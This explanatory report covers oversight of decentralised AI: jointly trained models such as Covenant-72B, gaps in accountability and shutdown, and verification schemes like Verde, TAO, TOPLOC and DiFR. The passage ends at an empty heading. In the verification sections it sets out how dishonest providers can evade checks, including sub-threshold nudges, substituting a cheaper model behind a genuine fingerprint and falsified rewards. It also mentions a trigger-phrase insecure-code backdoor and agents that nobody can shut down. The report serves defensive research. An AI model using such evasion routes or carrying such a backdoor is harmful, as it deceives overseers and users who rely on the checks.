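# Keeping distributed AI observable, attributable and correctable without a central operator

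## Distributed AI without a central operator, and what overseeing it requires

Distributed AI is artificial intelligence that many independently owned machines or parties jointly train, run or operate. An ordinary commercial model has a central operator, one company that can inspect the whole system, change it and switch it off. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards body NIST and the AI laboratories' own safety policies all assume that a developer, deployer or operator will answer for the system. Where no such party exists, the ability to inspect the system, assign responsibility and intervene has to come from mechanisms inside the system or from institutions that its participants set up.

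Writers don't yet agree on the terms. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" only for a single company training across several distant data centres, and "decentralised" for a community pooling its computers without a coordinator. "Distributed AI" in the sense above is closer to the paper's "decentralised", because a company with several data centres is still one operator.

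Strangers can train an AI model jointly without a central operator, each contributing computing power and sending in changes to a shared set of weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). People can also run a finished model on one another's machines. With BigScience's *Petals*, a user loads part of a large model and joins a network of people who serve the other parts. The network handles models of up to 405 billion weights on consumer-grade graphics cards, though slowly, at up to six tokens (word fragments) a second for a 70-billion-weight model. A prompt passes through several strangers' computers in turn, and the user cannot tell from the answer alone whether each machine ran its part of the model correctly.

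The remaining form has no shared model. Many parties each own an agent, and the agents deal with one another. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues expect personal assistants to number in the billions, and argue that only a decentralised framework could coordinate them without creating a surveillance state. Hu and Rong describe an extreme case, Spore.fun, a live experiment in which agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and spawn offspring, with five generations so far.

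### One round of joint training

Covenant-72B, a language model from March 2026, is an example of strangers training a model together. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, over ordinary internet connections and with no approved list of participants. However, the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware.

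A round begins with every participant holding the same weights, $\theta$. Participant $r$ then trains alone for 30 steps on an assigned slice of the text, about 11.8 million tokens' worth, and ends up with slightly different weights, $\theta_r$. The participant's update is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$$

All the machines collect the same $R$ updates, average them, and take the average away from the weights they started with:

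$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

The formula has a minus sign because $\Delta_r$ is the old weights minus the trained ones. The factor $\alpha$ sets how far the shared model moves. With $\alpha = 1$, which Covenant AI used for most of the run, the formula gives the average of all participants' local weights, ignoring compression. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three participants end at 0.46, 0.47 and 0.54. Their updates are 0.04, 0.03 and −0.04, the mean is 0.01, and the shared weight becomes 0.49. All participants now hold the same model again, and the next round can start.

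A full update at 32 bits per weight would take 288 gigabytes, far too much to send every 20 minutes over a normal connection, so participants compress it. They cut the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keep the 64 largest in each block and round those to 2 bits apiece. With another 12 bits to record each number's position, a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the whole update shrinks to roughly two gigabytes. Whatever a participant leaves out goes into a local buffer, whose values decay by 5 per cent a round and feed into later updates. The buffer makes updates harder to check, because reproducing one requires the participant's leftovers from earlier rounds as well as this round's text.

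### What stayed central

Lidin and colleagues call their participants "trustless peers", which is a fair description as far as entry is concerned, but very few parties controlled several other parts of the run. A validator, a participant that scores others' work, used a scheme called Gauntlet to decide which updates entered the average. It admitted at most 20 updates a round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included. Participants uploaded their updates to their own storage on Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service, and everyone downloaded the selected updates from there.

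The Covenant AI team also wrote the training recipe and changed it during the run. When fewer participants joined than the schedule assumed, the team held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps. When the model stopped improving around step 110,000, the team cut $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65. It then did the final fine-tuning offline, on 14.8 billion tokens. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public record that many machines hold and extend in linked blocks). CVJ.ch's *Bittensor und TAO* says a single foundation controls even this chain. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, complaining that one founder had too much power. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* found no independent confirmation of that accusation.

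Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of remaining centralisation. Algorithmic centralisation means the machines synchronise through a single server, and operational centralisation means an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors it. Covenant-72B had a good deal of operational centralisation. It also came close to algorithmic centralisation, because each machine did its own averaging but used a set of updates picked by the validator. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol free of both kinds, and Covenant-72B's protocol is not one either.

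A design without a selecting centre does exist on paper. In the formal model of Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, participant $i$ takes a training step and then mixes its weights with those of its neighbours:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the share that $i$ gives to $j$'s weights, and it is zero for machines that $i$ has no link to. If the network is connected and the shares balance, all copies converge towards a common optimum. The proof also requires conditions such as convexity (a loss surface with one valley), which large neural networks do not satisfy, so its guarantee does not cover them. The bigger difficulty for oversight is that this design has no single model to examine at any given moment.

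Each central part of Covenant-72B was a place where one party could have distorted the result, but also a place where someone could have intervened. If something had gone badly wrong during the training run, a worried participant or a court would have known whom to contact. That changed once the team published the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) under a licence that lets anyone run or retrain them.

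### How large these runs are

Training runs conducted over the internet are small by frontier standards. The most useful estimates come from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which measures runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. At six operations per weight per token, INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$. That puts Covenant-72B near the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest internet runs, which it estimates used about a thousandth of the computation of xAI's Grok 4. Covenant AI's network was working at roughly one three-hundredth of the rate of a frontier data centre. Those comparisons date from December 2025, and frontier training has grown since.

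Internet-based training has been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, it would catch up after five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold, because someone would have to supply the chips, and it doesn't expect internet-based training to catch up this decade. But it thinks today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on the computing power that volunteer science projects and Bitcoin assembled. Rules that rely on spotting large data centres would then miss quite capable models, though not the most capable ones.

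Claims to the size record deserve some suspicion. 0G Labs (2026) responded to the Covenant-72B announcement with a press release saying that it had trained a 107-billion-weight model with China Mobile the previous July and was now retraining it in public with open weights and checkable records. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a July opinion piece in Fair Observer, still gives the record to the 72-billion-weight run. The number of weights is a limited measure, since a large model may have had very little training. The same article mentions a June run by the company Pluralis whose participants would be harder to track, because it trained a model with only 8 billion weights but used thousands of assorted graphics cards, some of them from gaming machines.

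Openness and distribution are also separate. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the Marin project is training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion active for any one token, on 18 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, that takes about five times as much training compute as Covenant-72B. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and lets anyone follow the run live. It is a single project with an obvious operator, running on donated chips, yet outsiders can see more of it than of most distributed runs.

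### Observable, attributable, correctable

A system is observable when participants or outsiders can establish what it did and how it came to be. It is attributable when someone can trace an update or an action to the participant behind it and, if a victim needs redress, to a responsible person or organisation. It is correctable when someone can repair a known fault or stop the system, and the correction reaches the running copies. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others, although people tend to group them together as "oversight" or "control".

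If an unknown person releases a trading agent onto a public blockchain as unchangeable code, anyone can see its payments, but nobody knows whose it is or can stop it. With Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that pools payments to hide who paid whom, a court could identify someone responsible. Co-founder Alexey Pertsev received a prison sentence of more than five years in 2024, but the code kept processing payments. If someone instead rents server space under a false name and runs an agent inside sealed hardware that even the server's administrator cannot look into, the hosting company can shut down that copy without learning what the agent did or for whom.

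Hu and Rong name two of these failures. An accountability gap exists when there is no identifiable person or firm to instruct, license, sue or punish. An incapacitation gap exists when such a person is known, and may be willing to help, but cannot change the running system. Tornado Cash has only an incapacitation gap, while a pseudonymous agent on a server that the host can switch off has only an accountability gap. They argue that either gap defeats any rule that works by telling somebody what to do. They propose building constraints into the protocols that such systems run on.

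Hu and Rong themselves cite research that slightly complicates the Tornado Cash example. Although the code was out of reach, the research found that sanctions sharply reduced traffic through the service because the intermediaries around it complied. So even when the incapacitation gap is complete for the software, it can still be possible to reduce the harm.

Hu and Rong explain where the gaps come from by dividing decentralised AI into six layers, each of which can be held by one party or spread among many.

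| Layer | One party in control | Spread among many |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Users reach the model only through its developer | Altered copies circulate freely |
| Training | One company's cluster | Pooled machines, as in Covenant-72B |
| Compute | An identifiable cloud provider | Open markets for strangers' chips, some of them sealed |
| Harness (the prompts, tools, memory and guardrails that turn a model into an agent) | The platform sets it | Anyone can copy and change it |
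| Identity | A verified person or firm stands behind the agent | No traceable principal (the party on whose behalf an agent acts) |
| Ownership | One party can override or shut down | Nobody can |

They argue that no layer has to reach the right-hand column in full, because partial decentralisation compounds. An agent under pressure in one layer can move in another, for example from a cloud provider to a market for computing on strangers' chips. This seems right for Spore.fun, whose original deployers cannot inspect the agents, seize their funds or shut them down. It fits joint training less well. Covenant-72B used dispersed hardware and let anyone join, but outsiders could still put pressure on its single validator and single team. Which layers remain centralised probably matters more than how many do.

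### Hashes, signatures and dishonest participants

Nearly every mechanism for overseeing such systems relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits, that serves as its fingerprint. If one bit of the file changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. A participant can therefore publish the hash of an update today and reveal the update next week, and everyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. This use of a hash is called a commitment. It fixes the data but doesn't show whether they are any good, since a poisoned update can be hashed like any other.

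A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature on that exact file. Signing the hash of an update therefore links the update to a key, but attributing it to a person also requires a record that links the key to that person, such as a registry entry, a contract or a bank account. Even with such a record, someone else may have signed the update, because keys get stolen, lent and sold.

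A Byzantine participant is one that may depart from the rules in any way, through malice or malfunction. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Plain averaging has no defence against even one such participant. If the third participant in the earlier single-weight example sends an update of 3 instead of −0.04, the mean rises to about 1.02 and the shared weight becomes −0.52 instead of 0.49. That participant can control the result by choosing the size of its update. Covenant-72B reduced the effect of this attack by rescaling each update relative to the median size, so that no single participant could dominate. It is harder to stop a participant who sends normal-sized updates that push the model in a bad direction. Lui and colleagues make the related point that ledgers help with auditing but cannot by themselves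 prevent poisoning.

Sybil identities are multiple identities controlled by one party, and they defeat any rule that relies on counting participants. If a decision needs 11 votes out of 20 and new keys are free, one person with a laptop can supply all 11. The usual defence is to make identities harder to multiply by requiring stake (a deposit that the participant can lose), useful work, or proof of who one is. Sybil identities also make it hard to tell how many parties took part. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct participant IDs over their run and treat the figure as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change owners. That holds only if nobody registered more than one ID. If some did, the true number could be well above or well below 70.

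Privacy makes oversight harder. Singh and colleagues want participants to be able to stay anonymous, but concede that anonymity lets bad actors poison a system without consequence. They suggest a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce the guardrails. That may work, but somebody has to choose and oversee the super-nodes.

### Three grades of evidence

How much trust a mechanism deserves depends on how people have tested it. In live use, the mechanism runs with real money at stake or real adversaries present. In a controlled experiment, researchers set up the system themselves and usually plant the attackers. An argument or proof derives what must happen from stated assumptions, without running the system.

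Live use is the best evidence of whether a system works outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show what attacks the system faced. Covenant-72B paid its participants, so they had a reason to cheat, and the finished model still scores about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 (67.1 against 65.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense). Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in data and recipe. The result shows that an open run can survive whatever its participants tried. About a third of submissions never entered the average, some for poor quality or suspected copying and some perhaps because the 20 places were full, and nobody has a list of the bad updates that got through.

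An experimenter who planted ten poisoned updates can report that the filter caught eight, but the experimenter also chose the poison, and a paid attacker might think of something worse. A proof can cover every attack, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if its assumptions hold, and Sybil identities break assumptions such as "fewer than a third of participants are dishonest". Hu and Rong support their two gaps with argument and illustrate them with Tornado Cash, a live case from outside AI, and Spore.fun, an experiment they had already written about. The concepts are therefore sound enough to work with, but how often either gap occurs in practice is unknown.

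## Checking work by running it again

The most direct way to check a stranger's computation is to run it again and compare the results. Repeating all of it takes as much computing as the original run. A checker can reduce the work by repeating only a random sample. Alternatively, two parties can each do the whole job, and a referee examines only the point where their results first differ. One difficulty for both approaches is that two machines that run the same job correctly often return slightly different numbers.

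### Random spot checks

Suppose a participant returns 200 results, 10 of them false, and a checker re-runs each result with a probability of 10 per cent. Each false result has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} = 1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If the participant keeps cheating at that rate, the chance of catching at least one false result rises to about 96 per cent over three such batches. But a participant who submits a single false result has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. To catch that one result 95 per cent of the time, the checker would have to re-run 95 per cent of the work. Spot checks therefore work well against someone who habitually cuts corners to save money, but not against a saboteur who needs to cheat only once.

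The arithmetic assumes that the participant fixed all 200 results before learning which ones the checker would pick. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) enforces that order for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data). The provider doing the work saves a checkpoint every few steps and hashes a record of every step. At the end, it hands over a seal that covers all the records. The auditor draws steps at random only after receiving the seal. For each one, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and re-runs the training from there. The checkpoint has to include the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, because the next step depends on all of them.

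Checking 10 steps chosen at random from 200 gives a 5 per cent chance of including a false step if there is only one, 23 per cent if there are five and 41 per cent if there are ten. Checking a later step alone doesn't reveal an earlier false one. If a provider tampers with step 7 and then computes step 8 correctly from the tampered weights, a check of step 8 alone will pass. Re-running from the last checkpoint helps because it covers every step between the checkpoint and the target.

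Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, which they trained for 100 steps with three planted faults. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size zero but the re-run gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there, before reaching a skipped update at step 51, which a separate, targeted check rejected. Even with the early stop, the audit took 145 seconds, about 40% of the 363 seconds spent on training.

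The researchers also tried to catch more faults by sampling more heavily from steps whose reported loss (the model's error on its training text) or weight change looked unusual. This helped find steps with a wrongly raised learning rate, but not skipped updates, even though skipping work is the obvious way to cheat. Across three 200-step runs, the most unusual 15 per cent of steps contained 9 of the 15 steps with a raised learning rate, but in three matching runs they contained only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, sampling this way cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two learning-rate tests and raised it by 38 per cent for skipped updates. The savings are somewhat overstated because the researchers used their knowledge of the planted faults to set the sample sizes. The provider also writes the reports used to choose the samples, so it can smooth them to hide unusual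 steps.

Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme, also had checkers re-run selected stretches of training from saved checkpoints, but researchers later broke its guarantees.

### How Verde finds the first wrong step

If two providers do the same job and return different results, at least one of them is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to let a referee with very little computing power settle the dispute. It builds on refereed delegation, a method that Ran Canetti and two co-authors developed for ordinary computer programs.

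Take a training run of 8,000 steps. Both providers start from the same weights and follow the same recipe, and each saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all. At the end they each send the referee a hash of the final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result. If they differ, the search begins:

1. Each provider sends the hashes of its 20 checkpoints. Suppose they match up to step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600.
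2. Both providers re-run those 400 steps, this time saving every 20 steps, and send the new hashes. These match up to step 3,340 and differ at step 3,360.
3. Both re-run those 20 steps and save after every one. The first difference appears at step 3,347.
4. That one step consists of many operations, mostly matrix multiplications, in an order that both providers know in advance. Each provider sends one hash per operation, which covers the operation itself, the numbers going in and the numbers coming out. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
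5. The providers reveal their records of that operation. If one of them used the wrong operation, the referee can see this from the model's specification. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both providers agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that single operation and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

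A provider can't change its account halfway through, because the hash it sent for each step already commits it to the hashes of every operation in that step.

In the example each provider repeats 421 steps, about 5 per cent of the job. With $N$ checkpoints at each level, the share of training that a provider has to repeat is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

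For $N = 20$ that is under 6 per cent. With 100 checkpoints per level it falls to about 1 per cent, but the storage for a model with 8 billion weights grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Hashing after every step would avoid most of the re-running, but one hash of that model's training state took about 15 seconds in the researchers' test, too long to repeat thousands of times. The referee recomputes one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

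Verde needs only one honest provider, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. The referee also gets evidence against a particular provider, or at least against that provider's key. If every provider is dishonest but their answers differ, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false result. If they all give the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to examine. Sybil identities make this a practical worry, since seemingly separate providers may be the same person. Arun and colleagues point out that honest providers can also fail together, for instance if they rent machines in the same data centre.

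The guarantee follows by argument from these assumptions, so accepting it doesn't require trusting a test result. The drawback is that at least two providers must do the whole job even when nobody cheats. The other assumption, that honest providers always produce identical numbers, is false on ordinary hardware.

### Why honest machines get different answers

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which rounds them to a limited number of digits. As a result, the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. Starting with the last two should give −65,503, but the 16-bit format cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

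A graphics chip splits a long sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and combines the partial sums in an order that varies with the chip and the software. When Badash and colleagues ran one short multiplication on two Nvidia chips, the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020. Results can vary even on a single machine, because how it groups the work can depend on how many other users' requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same software ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts.

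Differences this small rarely matter to a user, but they change the hashes. Verde's referee would find a "first difference" between two honest providers and wrongly rule against one of them. A checker can avoid this by forcing all machines to compute identically, accepting small differences, or comparing only the numbers that rounding barely affects.

### Forcing identical results

RepOps, the software library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, fixes the order of additions. Each entry in a matrix product is the sum of many small products. RepOps adds up the terms within each entry in sequence. The chip can still work on different entries in any order, which keeps most of the parallelism. The results then match bit for bit on different chips.

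The sequential part takes extra time. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, RepOps added 58 per cent to the time for running the model and 67 per cent to the time for training it. Since two providers do the work, Verde uses at least 3.3 times the usual computing time for that training. On an older T4 chip, the training overhead was 374 per cent. For an 8-billion-weight Llama on an A100 with more memory, the overhead was 98 per cent for running and 126 per cent for a light form of fine-tuning. These overheads are still small compared with those of cryptographic proofs of the same work, which take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself.

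RepOps handles 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, while large training runs mostly use lower precision and many chips at once. RepOps couldn't have checked Covenant-72B, whose participants each contributed at least eight chips.

Xia and colleagues got identical results with less overhead by using deterministic settings in existing software and requiring the auditor to have the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. They re-ran 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. At 7 billion weights, deterministic training with sealed records took 13 to 50 per cent longer than ordinary training, with the higher figure for longer texts. Requiring matching hardware is reasonable when one firm fine-tunes a model for another, but in an open network of assorted gaming cards, the auditor would need a card of each type.

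The most ambitious use of forced reproducibility so far is a complete training run. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Verde, report training a 1-billion-weight language model so that outsiders can reproduce every operation from the first weights to the last checkpoint, with a hash published for every step. The matrix multiplications ran several times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, the team used less than about a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens that went into OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model does worse than OLMo on standard tests. Full reproducibility is therefore possible at this scale, but it used computing time that could have gone into a better model.

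Badash and colleagues avoid slowing the provider down at all. They ran multiplications designed to reveal the order of additions and the rounding rules in three families of Nvidia chips, then wrote a program that imitates each chip on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced 4,096 by 4,096 matrix products exactly in every test. The auditor only needs to know which chip the provider used. Because an ordinary processor is far slower than a graphics chip, this method looks better suited to a referee recomputing one disputed multiplication than to an auditor repeating a whole run. It also covers only matrix multiplications, and a full replay would need the other operations to match too.

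### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) works with the provider's existing chips and software, and sets two limits for each operation on how much the results of honest runs can differ. The first is the largest rounding error that the floating-point standard allows, which is safe but very loose. The second comes from running the model on several types of chip beforehand and measuring how much the results differ. For language models, the measured limits are a hundred to a thousand times tighter.

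A provider posts a hash of its answer, and the answer becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger must repeat the computation. If the results differ by more than the measured limit, the provider divides the model into, say, ten parts, and the challenger names the first part whose output is too far off. They repeat this with that part until one operation is left, which takes three rounds for a model of 1,000 operations. The theoretical limit may be enough to decide whether that operation was computed correctly. If it is too loose, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes using the measured limit.

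Any tolerance lets a dishonest provider nudge every operation by slightly less than the limit, in the hope that the nudges add up to a different answer. Yao and colleagues wrote attacks that search for such nudges. With only the theoretical limits, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. With the measured limits, no attack succeeded on any model tested, even after the researchers tripled them, and the check rejected no honest results. The provider's overhead on Qwen3-8B was 0.3 per cent. The disputes ran through a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, with no real money at stake.

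These results concern inference (running a finished model), where errors can build up over only one pass through the network. Training repeats the calculation thousands of times and feeds each result into the next. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for training because an attacker could accumulate small shifts across these steps that pass every individual check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) nevertheless describes an audit of both training and inference that accepts small floating-point differences and does the re-run inside sealed hardware. TAO's attack tests don't settle whether accepting such differences is safe for a long training run.

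### Fingerprints of a model's inner workings

Checking a language model's output is much faster than generating it, an advantage that checking training lacks. The model writes one token at a time, but a checker who has the finished text can run all of it through the model in a single pass. TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, uses this pass to compare the provider's internal calculations with the checker's.

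*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact way to record a model's activations, the long list of numbers it produces just before picking each token. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the list has 4,096 entries. Rounding errors mostly disturb the small entries, so once every 32 tokens the provider keeps only the 128 largest, with their positions. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for those 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

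The checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Each activation is a floating-point number, with an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits, and the checker compares these separately. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Swapping in a different model produced at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no misses in their tests.

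They acknowledge that their method may miss small changes to the prompt or light fine-tuning, and that it can't reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic when the hardware varies. It also can't establish which model wrote the text. A provider can use a small, cheap model for the slow work of writing, run the finished text through the large model once, and submit a genuine fingerprint.

The methods also differ in whom a user still has to trust:

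| Method | What the checker compares | Extra cost for the provider | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde with RepOps | Hashes, which must match exactly | 58–67% more time on a 1-billion-weight Llama, and a second provider repeats the job | The referee and at least one provider |
| TAO | The output of each operation, within a limit | 0.3% more time on an 8-billion-weight model | At least one challenger, and most of the committee if it has to vote |
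| TOPLOC | The largest activations, within a threshold | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token on a 13-billion-weight Llama | The validator |

### TOPLOC in a live training run

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The run divided the work differently from Covenant-72B. Strangers' machines downloaded the current model and used it to write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, but they never submitted changes to the weights. A trusted cluster adjusted the weights to make successful solutions more likely (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Writing the solutions took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training, so untrusted machines did roughly four-fifths of the computation.

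Each worker sent a TOPLOC fingerprint with its solutions, which slowed it by about 1 per cent. Trusted validators checked a random sample, usually within a minute, and workers didn't know which solutions the validators would pick. If a file of solutions failed, the worker lost its stake and its place in the run. These checks took place before the training cluster read the files, so a file that failed never reached the model. This is an advantage over a dispute that begins only after other participants have built on the bad result.

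The team added checks to cover some of TOPLOC's gaps. To detect text from a smaller model, validators looked at the large model's probability for each chosen token, because text from another model contains too many tokens that the large model would almost never choose. To stop workers from ending answers early, they required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end where the model gave at least a 10 per cent probability to stopping. A formula assigned each worker's problems based on its address and the training step, so that workers could not pick easy ones.

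The check on rewards was weaker. Workers ran the model's programs on their own machines and reported a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The only listed check on these rewards was that they fell within the allowed range. A worker who ran the model faithfully but reported a failed program as a success would have passed both this check and the fingerprint check.

INTELLECT-2 provides evidence from an actual run that this kind of checking is fast enough, and uses little enough compute, for two weeks of training with open participation. The run can't confirm TOPLOC's zero error rates, which come from laboratory tests with known faults. It also relied on central parties, since the trusted group ran the validators, the training cluster, the servers that distributed the weights and the program that assigned the work.

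### Later checks on running models

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a TOPLOC fingerprint shows that the right model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. Their alternative, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of tokens. Language models normally add random noise to the scores of all possible tokens and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker generate that noise from an agreed number, called a seed, the checker can work out which token should have come next. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where one didn't, the checker measured how far the provider's token scored below the expected one and averaged these gaps over many tokens.

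This method needed 300 tokens to reliably detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to save money. Subtler savings, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider does not have to compute or send anything extra, because the text itself is the evidence. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead. It needed only 2 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights and sent 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprints but, like TOPLOC, it cannot tell who wrote the text.

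Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC reliably detects compressed weights, while Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails. The fingerprint itself seems good enough, since in the later tests it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens once the researchers fitted the threshold to each model. Token-DiFR also has trouble with mixed hardware. For one 30-billion-weight model on two types of chip, its standard score couldn't separate a small change in the randomness setting from honest variation.

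Such checks are useful even where nobody is cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention that Moonshot AI compared its own version of its Kimi K2 model with versions run by outside companies, and some matched only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. They also cite a fault at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it. A checker who re-runs a sample would notice either problem, but couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was a bug or fraud.

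Some 2026 systems make model outputs reproducible and check them only on request. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that always gives the same output for the same input. It accepts each answer by default and re-runs it only if someone objects. A dishonest operator exposed by the re-run loses money. This keeps the normal cost close to that of unchecked inference, but a false answer stands unless someone repeats the work, and a user may have acted on it by then.

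### Faithful work on a harmful task

All these methods compare a computation with a specification of the model, training recipe and data. Suppose the agreed training file contains examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A provider who trains on that file as instructed will pass every replay, and so will every honest participant who repeats the work. Xia and colleagues put this case outside their audit's scope. They do bind the provider to a hash of each batch, which lets an auditor detect whether the file was swapped, but not whether the agreed file is harmful.

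The same limit applies to the training recipe. When the Covenant AI team reduced the size of its training steps partway through the run, a replay could have shown whether everyone applied the new setting, but not whether the change was wise.

Replay also requires access to the model and sometimes to the training data. Xia and colleagues' auditor sees the model, its checkpoints and the training data for the steps under review, and TAO assumes that the weights are public. A hospital that contributes to a shared model because it can keep its patient records at home can't hand those records to an auditor. Checking its work without seeing the data requires cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware.

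*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the referee's role from checking whether a computation was correct to judging which of two models is better. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and testing a prediction requires an expensive experiment. Two well-resourced parties, one of them honest, give the referee answers and contest each other's claims. In the simplest setting, where every prediction is either right or wrong, the referee needs only one experiment to choose, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most slightly above the better one's.

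This is a mathematical result, and in the general case the two parties may need an impossibly long time to do their part. It also assumes that there is a correct answer to look up. A laboratory can supply one for proteins, but participants in a dispute over whether some training data are harmful would first have to agree on a standard.

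## Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware

A hospital that can't show an auditor its patient records can still let outsiders check how it trained a shared model. It can send a cryptographic proof, a file that anyone can check without seeing the private data and that is practically impossible to forge. Or it can train on sealed hardware, which isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program is running. Proofs still take a lot of computation, though much less than in early 2025. Sealed hardware adds little computation, but users must trust the chip maker, and it can hide a harmful system just as effectively as it hides patient records.

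### From a network to a proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It is succinct if it is much shorter than the computation it covers and much faster to check. For a language model, the statement is roughly "the model with this fingerprint gave this reply to this prompt". Proving it takes four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights. In the hash-based systems, it encodes them with an error-correcting code, hashes the pieces, then hashes the hashes together until one is left, and publishes that last hash.
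2. Engineers translate the network into equations over whole numbers. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock.
3. The prover runs the model, commits to every intermediate value and builds a proof that all these values satisfy the equations.
4. The checker tests the proof against the published hash, the prompt and the reply, without needing the weights.

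As the previous section showed, random spot checks usually miss a single false result among many. The error-correcting code removes this weakness. If a prover changes even one weight, about half of the encoded data changes, so a small random sample will almost certainly expose the change. *Sable*, a proof system for language models, uses 153 random queries. Solberg (2026) calculates that a false proof would pass with a probability of about 1 in $10^{31}$, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

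### Matrix products and everything else

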